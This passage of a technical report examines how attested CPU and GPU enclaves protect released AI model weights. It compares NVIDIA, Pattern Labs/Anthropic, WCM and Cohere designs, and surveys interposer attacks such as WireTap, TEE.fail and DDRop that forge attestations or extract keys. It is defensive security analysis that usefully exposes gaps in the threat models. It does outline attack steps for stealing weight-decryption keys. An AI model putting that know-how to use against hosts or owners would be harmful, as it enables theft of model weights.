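PowerDVD, the video player mentioned earlier, downloaded its device keys from CyberLink's server after an attestation. CyberLink still trusted out-of-date machines, so van Schaik and colleagues could use an attestation key taken with Foreshadow. They ran CyberLink's download program outside SGX, signed its attestation with the stolen key and received genuine device keys. They then added these keys to VLC, a free media player, and played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX. The same keys would have let them copy the disc.

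AACS can revoke device keys. It arranges players as the leaves of a tree and gives each player keys for parts of the tree. Each PowerDVD player had 253 such keys. To revoke a player, the licensing body designs the media key block of future discs so that only the remaining players can obtain the media key. The researchers compared the blocks on published discs and found that successive versions had revoked 45 players in nine groups and then 1,000 players in a single group.

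A revoked player can still play every disc made before its revocation, because those discs contain the old block. Revocation also doesn't affect a film that someone has already decrypted and saved, because playing it requires no key.

This system had known limits from the start. *Content Protection for Optical Media* (Independent Security Evaluators, 2005) noted that revocation stops keys from decrypting future titles. It added that revoking individual players is practical only if successful attacks are rare or expensive, which is hard to guarantee once someone has a technique that works against a particular model of player.

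Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a post from the university's technology policy centre, reports that the licensing body revoked a set of leaked keys for the first generation of AACS, so new discs rejected them. The company SlySoft had secretly extracted a key from another player, and it waited until after the revocation to update its copying software with that key. The licensing body could revoke this key too, but discs already in shops would remain copyable for months.

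Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) had modelled this contest a few months earlier. In the model, an attacker breaks into a new player every C days on average. The attacker can use it to decrypt any existing disc, but this lets the licensing body identify the player and exclude it from future discs. The attacker therefore has a reason to wait for more discs to come out before using it. A thief with an attestation key has a similar reason to keep the theft secret, because the manufacturer can revoke only the keys it knows are stolen.

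Van Schaik and colleagues recommended that CyberLink divide its users into small groups with different keys. If a pirated film appeared, a feature of the newest AACS version could help identify the group whose keys had decrypted it. This would limit how many players CyberLink had to revoke and which later discs the thief could open. But CyberLink's use of SGX was already nearing its end. Intel had removed SGX from its Core processors, starting with the 11th generation, and CyberLink could not support the discs on those machines.

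### How closely weights match these cases

In each case, other people hold a ciphertext of a fixed secret, and a small key decrypts it. The old transaction or the film corresponds to the weights W, the public ledger or the disc to the ciphertext C, and the seed or title key to the key K. Secret Network could change its seed, and AACS could exclude a player, but neither could stop the old keys from decrypting the ciphertext that people already held.

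They also share the problem of many holders. If each of n machines has an independent chance p of leaking a secret that they all hold, the chance that at least one leaks it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 machines has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63%. This figure is only a rough guide because machines with the same hardware flaw are not independent, but the risk still grows with the number of hosts who could exploit the flaw. A weight owner has the advantage of choosing its hosts, whereas Secret Network admitted anyone with a suitable computer.

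Model weights are much larger than the seed, but they can still leak from memory. *CacheOut* reports leaking neural network weights from other programs and virtual machines. A large model's size makes this much harder, but it protects the weights only if the attacker cannot get K, which is as small as the seed. The approved software can erase K from memory after loading the model, but a malicious host can restart the machine and attack while K is in use, just as the researchers who attacked Secret Network made its enclave open its sealed file when they were ready.

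Stolen information also loses value at different rates. A person's payment history can stay sensitive for decades, so an attacker loses little by waiting. Model weights lose commercial value as better models appear, which makes an old sealed file or ciphertext less attractive each year. Films also lose commercial value with age, and revoking a player protects a film company's next releases. But if a weight owner is mainly concerned about misuse, a copy may remain dangerous long after it has lost its commercial value.

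The last difference is who has the ciphertext. Anyone could download Secret Network's ledger or buy a disc, so anyone who obtained a leaked key could use it immediately. If a model's owner sends the ciphertext C only to chosen hosts, an outsider who steals only the key K has nothing to decrypt, but a dishonest host already has C and needs only K.

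## Model weights placed behind attestation, 2023 to 2026

Secret Network and PowerDVD kept their secrets in enclaves on ordinary CPUs. NVIDIA's GPUs, which large AI models need, had no protected mode until the Hopper generation, and NVIDIA began offering it on the H100, Hopper's main chip, in 2023. A weight owner could then ask for evidence about both the CPU that decrypts the weights and the GPU that runs the model.

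Several companies have since published designs that use this evidence. The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out general principles, and NVIDIA's 2026 reference architectures cover proprietary models on customers' own machines. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for deciding where weights may be decrypted (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). That same month, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) described a hosted service that hides customers' data from Cohere, which runs the service.

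These designs protect different things. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between a confidential model, whose weights are hidden from the host, and confidential data, the prompts and answers that only the customer can see. A system can provide either one alone. NVIDIA's architectures are meant to protect both, and WCM is meant to protect the weights. In its documentation, Cohere promises secrecy only for the customer's data.

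### What the GPU's protected mode adds

NVIDIA gives each Hopper GPU its own identity key at the factory and certifies the public half, so the GPU can prove that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip and which one it is. Unlike SGX's group signatures, these individual keys let a key release service refuse one GPU, and let NVIDIA revoke one certificate, without affecting the rest.

The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it measures that firmware at startup. NVIDIA also publishes signed reference values, the measurements that each released version should produce. The service compares the GPU's attestation with these values. A match shows only that the GPU runs a version NVIDIA released.

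The protected mode also secures the connection between the two processors. When the confidential VM starts, its driver checks the GPU's identity and the two agree on a session key. The H100 cannot read the VM's protected memory directly, so the driver encrypts each block of data and places it in a buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU then fetches the block and decrypts it. The host can read only ciphertext from the buffer. The mode also disables the GPU's debugging tools and performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing.

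The CPU encrypts the confidential VM's memory, but Hopper does not encrypt the GPU's main memory. The GPU protects the unencrypted weights there by blocking requests from outside. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to attach a probe to them than to a memory module on a circuit board. An attacker who got past the GPU's access controls could read the weights without a key.

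A large model also needs many GPUs. The two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would fill at least 25 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over fast connections that NVIDIA calls NVLink. Hopper, the H100's generation, leaves this traffic unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it, and the Rubin generation of 2026 extends the protected mode across a whole rack of CPUs and GPUs. This encryption protects data moving between chips, but not the weights stored in each GPU's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the connections between GPUs from the scope of their paper.

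### Why the CPU can still give the weights away

The GPU could in principle do without the CPU's protection. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the GPU's TEE can obtain the decryption key, and the CPU passes along ciphertext it cannot read, so a flaw in the CPU would not expose the weights. In another, the GPU has no protected mode, and the system attaches it to the CPU's TEE. Data then crosses to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight".

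NVIDIA's mode uses the arrangement with a TEE on each processor, in which the confidential VM decrypts the weights before the GPU receives them. An attacker who can read the VM's memory can take K while the model loads, read the weights as they pass through, or take the session key and use it later to decrypt recorded traffic to the GPU.

An attacker with a forged CPU attestation can obtain K even if the release policy also requires evidence from a GPU. Researchers have met that requirement by borrowing the attestation of a genuine GPU.

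A flaw in the GPU can also expose the weights, even if the CPU is sound, because the GPU holds them in readable form while the model runs. The weights are safe only while both processors work correctly, so the weight owner has to follow security notices from NVIDIA and from Intel or AMD, and set a minimum version for each in the release policy.

The published designs depend on both the CPU and the GPU. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the hardware and firmware of both, along with Intel's attestation service, among the components a customer must trust. According to Pogorelec, a WCM key release service always checks the CPU's attestation and also checks the GPU's if the policy requires it.

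### Who has the machine and who holds the key

In NVIDIA's architectures, a platform operator runs the machine on the customer's premises or in a cloud account the customer controls. NVIDIA has published one version for confidential VMs that the operator starts directly and another for containers under Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across many machines. NVIDIA lists almost the same protections and exclusions for both, although the untrusted administrators in the Kubernetes version control a whole cluster.

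NVIDIA's documents assign key release to a separate authority but do not specify who fills this role. The supplier of the confidential computing software should not have the model's keys unless the parties have explicitly chosen it to run the release service. NVIDIA's worked examples use components from two other companies, Canonical and Fortanix.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key release service. The first is a cloud company's own key service, but if that company also hosts the model, the model's owner must trust it not to use the key. The owner can instead run the service on its own machine, but must then secure the connection over the internet and write software that checks attestations correctly, which the paper calls a potentially challenging engineering task. The third option puts the service inside the TEE that runs the model, so the key never leaves protected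 memory.

The third option gives the best protection against a dishonest cloud company, but it makes a hardware flaw harder to handle. A flaw that exposes the model's TEE can also expose the key service, and the owner has no separate machine on which to disable the key.

WCM divides authority between the model's builder and a custodian, who both sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software and required hardware evidence. The custodian runs the key release service, according to an Agentic AI Foundation article by Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer. The service has to know in advance which manifest to apply, because otherwise someone could send it their own manifest with valid signatures. A weight owner that is not also the custodian depends on the custodian to refuse a key when a flaw becomes public.

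Cohere runs its service on a cloud provider's machines, and the customer, rather than the model's owner, decides whether to trust the attestation result. The customer's software checks that result, which comes from Intel's service, then encrypts each prompt to a key that the TEE generated and never shared with Cohere. Cohere does not describe releasing secret weights to an untrusted host.

Releasing a model's weights puts the whole model at risk at once. A customer's prompts can also be fixed secrets, but the customer sends them one at a time and can stop after learning of a flaw, so only the prompts the machine processed during the exposure window are at risk.

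The table compares the designs on the points that matter after a hardware flaw. "Owner" means the weight owner, except in Cohere's row, where it means the customer, who sends a secret.

| Design | Who runs the machine | Who releases the key | What the owner can withdraw | Provision for a later hardware flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Cloud company or customer | A service in one of three places | Access to the key for retired or flawed TEEs | Watch for disclosures and patch promptly |
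| NVIDIA | Platform operator, often on the customer's premises | A separate key-release authority | Future releases of the key | Software supplier is responsible for patching |
| WCM | Customer | The custodian | Future releases, and permission to keep running | Check revocation data before each release |
| Cohere | Cloud provider, with Cohere operating the service | No release of weights described | Future prompts | Lists hardware leaks as a remaining risk |

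### Advice for a flaw found later

None of these designs includes a way to recover weights that a flawed machine has already decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closest to addressing this problem directly. They class hardware flaws as systemic risks, which a system inherits from the components it relies on. Their list of these risks also includes hardware tampered with before delivery, a broken encryption method and the theft of the keys that sign attestations.

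They advise owners to watch for newly published flaws and patch promptly. For models that need the highest level of security, they repeat a recommendation by the research organisation RAND that the owner employ experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights. This could shorten the exposure window, because the owner might find a flaw before an attacker does, but the search would not show whether an attacker had already found it.

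Two of their other suggestions reduce the damage from a stolen key. An owner can keep the key release service offline except when a machine needs to load the model, so that someone with a forged attestation has fewer opportunities to use it. An owner can also avoid protecting too many copies of the model with one key. Suppose host 1 and host 2 receive the same weights W under different keys:

C₁ = Enc(K₁, W)

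C₂ = Enc(K₂, W)

A thief with K₁ can decrypt C₁ but not C₂. This protects W if the thief can reach only the second host's copy, but a thief who has both K₁ and C₁ can recover all of W without C₂.

WCM sets a time limit on each release. If the software running the model fails to renew its permission, it must stop answering requests and wipe the key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's article, Siddique cautions that a program's record of wiping a key does not prove that the key is gone from memory. Siddique also points out that an approved measurement does not make software safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, attestation does not remove it.

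The evidence so far that WCM works concerns ordinary operation. OPAQUE said it had run the key exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration runs entirely within one ordinary program and uses invented attestations and a placeholder key. Pogorelec reports that all 91 of the standard's public checks pass, but that they test only the protocol's logic and do not verify GPU signatures.

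Siddique's example for the Agentic AI Foundation used the same kind of invented evidence. The service released the placeholder key when the measurement was approved and withheld it when the measurement had changed. This is a useful test of whether the service can detect altered software, but it does not cover a flawed processor or a stolen attestation key. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem of stolen keys and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

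### Exclusions and the promise of exclusive control

NVIDIA promises that the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights" when the model runs on a customer's premises. The threat model in the same set of documents is narrower. It covers an administrator who tries to read the VM's memory, a thief who looks for readable weights on the disk, and the use of standard debugging tools. NVIDIA then lists what the architecture does not protect against:

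- a malicious software image from the model provider
- vulnerable code in the program that runs the model
- an application that logs customers' data
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels
- physical attack

A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or its effect on a cache. Foreshadow used a side channel, but the ÆPIC Leak is harder to classify because it read data directly. NVIDIA's list does not name design errors like the one behind the ÆPIC Leak. The architecture relies on the hardware working correctly, and the software supplier is responsible for patching.

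Excluding physical attacks from the threat model matters more on a customer's premises than in a cloud data centre. A customer who rents a cloud machine cannot normally touch it, and the cloud company's guards and locks provide some of the protection that the hardware lacks. On the customer's premises, the guards may work for the party that the weight owner does not trust. That party can open the machine, attach equipment and take as long as it likes. NVIDIA's architecture excludes physical attacks from its threat model even though it is designed for places where the host has the best opportunity to carry them out.

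The promise and the threat model can both be accurate if "exclusive control" has a limited meaning. NVIDIA says privileged staff should not be able to see the weights or keys "through normal platform control", so an administrator using ordinary tools should fail to see them. If the host exploits a hardware flaw or probes the machine, the owner has exclusive control only over the release policy. A weight owner who reads the introduction but not the threat model could easily think the promise covers more.

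Cohere lists similar risks in more cautious wording. It says its design has not fully eliminated the risk of side channels or of attacks that need deep physical access, such as probing the chip. It also acknowledges that outsiders cannot inspect some of the firmware from the hardware and cloud companies, although attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and which version it is. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data. This may help auditors find faults in Cohere's code, but it will not reveal a flaw in the processor.

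Pattern Labs and Anthropic take their general threat model from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Under that model, the goal is to limit the operator's access enough that an attack is not "economically or logically viable" while the program runs. Whether an attack is economically viable depends on what the TEE protects. An attack that costs $100,000 makes little sense against a small company's payroll records, but could be cheap compared with training a leading AI model. One machine can also hold the entire model, so a single success may repay the cost.

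RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security. The top two are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and they assume attackers as capable as the leading states. At these levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, on three conditions. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must include protection against physical attack, generate and keep the weights' encryption key itself, and run only audited and signed code.

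NVIDIA's architectures do not meet the first condition, because they exclude physical attacks from their threat model. They also appear to miss the second, because a separate authority holds the key and sends it to the machine. They can meet the third if the parties agree to source review and an outside audit. By RAND's standard, these architectures are not sufficient for the models that would be most dangerous to lose.

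According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, such gaps exist because Intel designed SGX to protect films and other media on desktop computers, and companies then adopted it for the cloud since it already existed and customers wanted something quickly. Researchers have spent a decade documenting the resulting weaknesses. The argument applies better to the CPU than to the GPU, whose protected mode NVIDIA built for data centres. But releasing weights to a customer's premises is close to PowerDVD's use of SGX, because both are meant to let a machine use content without letting its owner copy it.

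### The vendors' case for releasing weights

Vendors argue that model owners should compare attested hardware with the alternatives customers would accept. Some customers insist on running models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that keep data within one country. Pogorelec explains that once such a customer has readable weights, the owner has a contract but no technical way to enforce it. If the owner refuses to send the weights, the customer has to use another model. NVIDIA adds that heavy users want more predictable costs than per-request pricing gives them, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention faster responses when the model runs close to its users.

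In Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, Lahiri (2026) also argues that organisations need new ways to verify machines outside the data centre before releasing models, credentials or sensitive data to them.

The case for attested hardware is strong when the owner would otherwise send readable weights. An employee of the customer could copy an ordinary file in minutes with no special knowledge. With attested hardware, the employee would need a working attack on a processor or a way to corrupt the release process. Everything on NVIDIA's list of exclusions would also threaten unprotected weights, so the hardware removes some risks without adding comparable ones. The main danger is that owners may trust it too much. An owner that would have sent readable weights to five well-known customers might send encrypted weights to a hundred, and a single hardware flaw could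 expose the model at all of them.

The case is weaker where the owner would otherwise keep the model on its own machines, because the owner gains customers but takes on a new risk. NVIDIA's comparison of hosted services, open weights and confidential computing also omits hosted services, such as Cohere's, that use attested hardware to hide prompts from their operator. A customer concerned only about the privacy of its data can use such a service without having the weights on its premises. The service would not satisfy a customer legally required to run the machines itself, and the cloud company would still have physical access to hardware that holds the weights.

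The damage from a hardware flaw also depends on the model. Many companies adapt openly published models to their own data, and a thief who steals one of these gains only what the adaptation added, because anyone can download the original. The loss may still be serious if the adapted weights reveal something about the company's private data. A developer releasing its most capable proprietary model has far more to lose from the same flaw.

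## Memory-bus attacks that no update repairs, 2025 and 2026

Intel's recovery scheme depends on patching a flaw so that a service can refuse any machine without the patch. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks on Intel and AMD servers that no patch stops: Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot to monitor or alter the traffic between the processor and memory. The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt that memory, which a patch cannot change because the encryption engine is a fixed circuit inside the chip.

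Researchers had attacked this connection, the memory bus, before. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that memory addresses cross the bus unencrypted, so an attacker could follow which parts of memory an enclave used. The data stayed encrypted, and the equipment cost about $170,000. The newer attacks cost at most about $1,000 and defeat the encryption's protection.

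### What server memory encryption leaves out

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but an attacker with access to the memory bus can still alter data or replace it with an older copy. Integrity protection lets the processor detect altered data, and freshness protection lets it detect data that was once valid but is now out of date.

Intel's original SGX, for desktop and laptop computers, had both. It gave each block of memory a counter that rose with every write, and mixed the counter into the encryption. If A is the block's address, v its counter, M the data and E encryption under the processor's memory key, then in simplified form the ciphertext X was:

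X = E(A, v, M)

Writing the same value twice produced two different ciphertexts, and an old ciphertext no longer matched the current counter.

The processor has to protect the counters too, because an attacker could otherwise restore an old counter along with the old data. SGX arranged them in a tree where each node protects the nodes below it, and the processor stores the top node internally. To read one block, the processor may have to check a node at every level. With 64-byte blocks and eight branches at each node, 512 megabytes of memory need about 8 million counters and eight levels. A terabyte needs about 17 billion counters and twelve levels, and the extra checks slow the machine down.

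Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, explain that Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Server processors leave out the counter:

X = E(A, M)

On servers, Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP all use deterministic memory encryption, which means that the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. The same data produces different ciphertexts at different addresses.

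Deterministic encryption leaks information even to someone who cannot break the cipher. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a fixed address, an observer sees only two ciphertexts there and can tell whenever the answer changes. Once the observer learns which ciphertext means "yes", they can read every later answer. With more possible values, the observer needs a larger dictionary that matches ciphertexts to data. This method works when the program handles a secret in small pieces with few possible values, but it reveals nothing useful about a long random number that the program writes only once.

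The missing counter also allows replay. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, the processor decrypts it correctly and cannot detect that it is old.

Desktop SGX resisted these attacks, but its protected memory was far too small for a large model. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued desktop SGX, partly because of its performance.

### Two attacks on DDR4 servers

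Battering RAM and WireTap became public in autumn 2025. Both work on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory types in current use. The attacker must be able to install an interposer and must control the server's ordinary software, as a host does.

Battering RAM uses an interposer to alter traffic on the memory bus. It followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same research group that used a tampered memory module to make two addresses refer to the same physical location. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicates at startup. The interposer behaves normally during that check. Afterwards, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025), it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

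Intel's server SGX encrypts all enclaves under one memory key, so an attacker can feed a victim's ciphertext to their own enclave and read the decrypted data. AMD's SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each virtual machine its own key. However, an attacker can still replay an old launch measurement so that a virtual machine with a back door passes attestation as the approved one.

WireTap passively records ciphertexts from the memory bus and builds a dictionary from them. Its setup costs about $1,000, including the logic analyser that records the signals, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers slowed the bus so that second-hand equipment could keep up. They then took control of an SGX enclave and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, as SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports. They used this key to forge the attestation that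 obtained the seed of Secret Network's test network.

*Security Highlight* (2025), from the electronic test equipment maker Keysight, points out that threat models for confidential computing had always excluded physical attacks. People accepted this partly because such attacks seemed to need an expensive laboratory. The two DDR4 attacks showed that older servers could be attacked without one, but the newest confidential computing servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap.

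### TEE.fail and the key from an updated machine

TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues published on 28 October 2025, extended the listening attack to DDR5. They built the interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. The researchers also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

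The researchers' equipment could watch only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to enable SGX or TDX. So they worked out which physical addresses belong to which channel and changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. They cleared the processor's caches to force the data onto the bus, and paused the protected program at chosen points to match the recording to the program's steps.

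Their main target was an Intel enclave that both SGX and TDX depend on for attestation. This enclave holds the provisioning certification key (PCK), which Intel certifies separately for each processor. The PCK signs the machine's attestation keys, so anyone who copies it can create attestation keys that verifiers will accept.

The enclave leaks the PCK when it signs something. Let d be the private key, h the hash of the message, q a fixed public number and u a secret number that the enclave chooses at random for this one signature. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. The enclave computes r from u, and s as follows:

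s = u⁻¹(h + r·d) mod q

Anyone who learns u can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = (s·u − h)·r⁻¹ mod q

To compute r, the program splits u into groups of a few bits and uses each group to pick an entry from a small table of precomputed values. Four-bit groups, for example, need a table of 16 entries. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for these entries. Each time the program used an entry, they matched its ciphertext to the dictionary and learned the next few bits of u. They recovered the whole key from one signing operation.

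The machine had every available update, and Intel's service gave it the status "UpToDate". The researchers could use the machine's PCK to sign any SGX or TDX attestation from a computer with no protection. They describe this as the first extraction of an attestation key from a fully trusted TDX system.

A policy that also requires evidence from a GPU did not stop them. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. The attestation proves that a genuine GPU exists and has its protected mode on, but the services they tested did not establish that the GPU was connected to the machine making the request. The researchers were therefore able to run two applications, a programming notebook host and a language model front end, outside any TEE while both passed NVIDIA's attestation. A weight owner's key release service with the same gap would send K to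 an ordinary computer.

The team, some of whom had extracted Secret Network's seed in 2022, also broke the network without using Intel's attestation keys. They monitored the memory traffic of a node's enclave, recovered the private key it used to receive the network's master key, and decrypted the master key. Better protection for Intel's enclaves would therefore not have prevented this attack. In a release of weights, the equivalent target is the private key that the TEE generates along with pk. An attacker who recovers it can decrypt Enc(pk, K), which has already passed through the host's network, even though the release itself was genuine.

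Secret Labs said on the network's behalf that neither data nor funds were at risk, because TEE.fail was an extension of WireTap and it had already taken measures against WireTap. Such measures can keep new attackers out, but they do not affect a copy of an earlier key.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential VM on AMD processors. Its code was written to run in the same time whatever the key, which defeats timing attacks but not this one. AMD had added a feature that hides a VM's ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the bus.

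TEE.fail recognises values from a dictionary and cannot read memory directly, so using it to recover the weights W themselves would be impractical. The attacker would instead target the small keys that lead to K.

### DDRop and writes that never arrive

DDRop (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues), published in September 2026, is the first attack to alter traffic on DDR5 memory. DDR5 sends commands in a different format from older memory, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical, so DDRop uses the memory's error handling instead. Its interposer introduces an error into a write command, which the memory module then discards, and blocks the signal that would have reported the error. The processor continues as if it had written the new data, while the old data remains in memory.

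The parts for each DDRop device cost $159 when the researchers built ten, excluding assembly and development. An attacker needs control of the server's ordinary software and one visit to install the device, which takes minutes. Everything after that happens in software. TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus, which someone might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. The team has published the circuit designs and firmware, so others can build the device without repeating the research.

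DDRop affects Intel TDX, server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and its most detailed results concern TDX. TDX keeps a table for each confidential VM that translates the VM's addresses into physical ones. Trusted Intel firmware manages these tables and encrypts them under the VM's key, so the host should not be able to change them. The attack starts with a confidential VM of the attacker's own:

1. The attacker leaves data in a block of memory that will decrypt, under their VM's key, into table entries of their choice.
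2. The host asks the firmware to use that block for a new address table, and the firmware writes empty entries over the old data.
3. The interposer drops those writes, so the attacker's entries remain.
4. The attacker's VM can now reach any physical address in the machine, including memory that belongs to other VMs and to the firmware.

This works every time. What the attacker can do next depends on which of two integrity modes the machine uses.

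In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker can overwrite the settings of someone else's VM, including the one that controls debugging. The host is not normally allowed to debug a production VM. The attacker does not know the victim's key, so whatever they write decrypts to random data, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. The host can then use Intel's own debugging commands to copy the victim's memory in readable form. Afterwards it restores the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation looks the same as before. If that VM is loading a model, its memory contains K and the weights being sent to the GPU.

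The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, stores a short check value with each block, computed with the key of the VM that wrote it. If the attacker's VM overwrites another VM's memory, the check fails, which stops the debugging attack. But a dropped write leaves both the old block and its old check value in place, so the check still passes.

The attacker can therefore still tamper with their own VM in either mode. They start a VM containing any software they choose, then overwrite its launch measurement with that of the approved software. When the VM requests an attestation, the firmware issues a valid attestation containing the false measurement.

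Requiring the stronger mode thus protects a VM that is already running the owner's software, but it does not protect the release. A host could start a rogue VM with the approved measurement, receive K and decrypt its copy of C. The nonce check would not help, because the attestation is new. The attacker does not need to steal an attestation key, because the genuine hardware signs the false statement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also separates the results by mode, and describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

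The table compares the four attacks. All of them require both physical access and control of the server's software.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Platforms | What the researchers obtained | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Readable SGX memory, and false measurements on AMD | Its redirection is impractical on DDR5 |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | An attestation key | Recognises values but cannot read all memory, and slows the bus |
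| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | A PCK from an updated Intel machine, and signing keys from an AMD VM | Same as WireTap |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | False TDX measurements, and readable TDX memory in the default mode | The stronger TDX mode prevents reading other VMs |

These demonstrations took keys, memory and attestations rather than the weights of a released model, but a host that obtains K needs nothing more.

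### No fixed version for a policy to require

After Foreshadow, a weight owner could have raised the minimum security version number in the release policy and refused every machine below it. No similar measure works against memory-bus attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine in current processors, and they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The Battering RAM researchers also confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can remove the flaw.

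If Intel raised the version number for another reason, each machine would compute a new PCK, and services that enforced the new version would reject the stolen one. But a host with an interposer could extract the new key in the same way. TCB recovery depends on the patched machine keeping its new keys secret, which these machines cannot do against someone who controls their memory bus.

An owner also gets no warning from the usual sources. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that Intel planned neither a patch nor a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Affected machines keep the status "UpToDate" because they have every available update. If an owner has automated the response to new patches and CVEs, nothing would trigger it.

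The exposure window for a patchable flaw ends when the host installs the patch and the service stops accepting unpatched machines. With these attacks, the window stays open as long as someone who might install an interposer can reach a machine that holds the key or can obtain it. It may also have opened before the owner sent the weights. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's support forum, a user named Elod pointed out that someone could extract a processor's PCK months or years before the processor is installed, for example before selling it second-hand, and use the PCK later. Elod asked whether renewing the PCK and then locking up the machine would restore trust.

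Locking up the machine protects it only against later visitors. A key that a previous owner copied stays valid, so the machine would also need a new PCK that verifiers accept in place of the old one. If the weight owner distrusts the host, a lock doesn't help, because the host can open it.

A new chip design could repair the flaw, but *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for one as unrealistic as of 2026. Without a new design, the hardware maker's main remedy is to revoke the certificates of individual processors, which requires knowing which ones to revoke.

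### The forged attestations of November 2025

Intel used this remedy after TEE.fail became public. The researchers had built a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine key, much as some of them had done on Twitter after SGAxe. Intel added the certificate for the bot's key to its revocation lists and asked services to use a copy dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, twelve days after the paper's publication.

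Each service had to fetch the new list before the revocation could protect it. The bot came with a sample program for checking its attestations, but the program contained a copy of the old list, and Intel warned that the false attestations would continue to pass its check. A key release service that stores the list to save time or to work offline would also accept them until it next updated the list.

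This case was easy to handle because the researchers had announced the theft, and anyone could request an attestation from the bot and see which certificate backed it. The certificate belonged to a single processor, so Intel could revoke it without affecting others. The group signatures used in early SGX had made this much harder. Intel also asked anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine key to report it.

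A thief needs only one successful request to get a model, so they have no reason to run a public bot. That request looks ordinary in the release log. The model's owner might notice the same processor's certificate arriving from two places, or a request made when the operator had not restarted the machine. These signs could expose an outsider who stole a key from somebody else's machine, but they are much weaker against a dishonest host, who can send the false request from the expected network and say that the machine had restarted.

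DDRop leaves even less evidence, because the attestation key never leaves the processor and no copy can turn up elsewhere. Intel could revoke the processor's certificate if it learned of the attack, but the only direct evidence may be a circuit board inside a server that the attacker controls.

An owner would therefore most likely learn of a quiet theft from an informer, a police investigation or the model turning up somewhere it should not be. Revoking the key then would stop it from opening further releases. The lack of any revocation is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, since Intel can list only the keys that someone has reported or found.

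### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. In its announcement on TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Underhill reports that after WireTap, Intel also said its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and does not protect against altered or replayed data.

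The manufacturers had said so in advance. A Google review of TDX describes its threat model as mainly covering malicious software and firmware on the host. That danger is common. TDX still protects a customer's memory from a remote intruder who takes over a cloud company's management software, because that intruder cannot insert a circuit board. Intel's advice to protect machines physically makes sense when the customer trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings.

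According to SecurityWeek, Intel also recommended Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, a feature of some Xeon processors, as additional protection against Battering RAM. But TDX is built on that feature, and TEE.fail and DDRop broke TDX.

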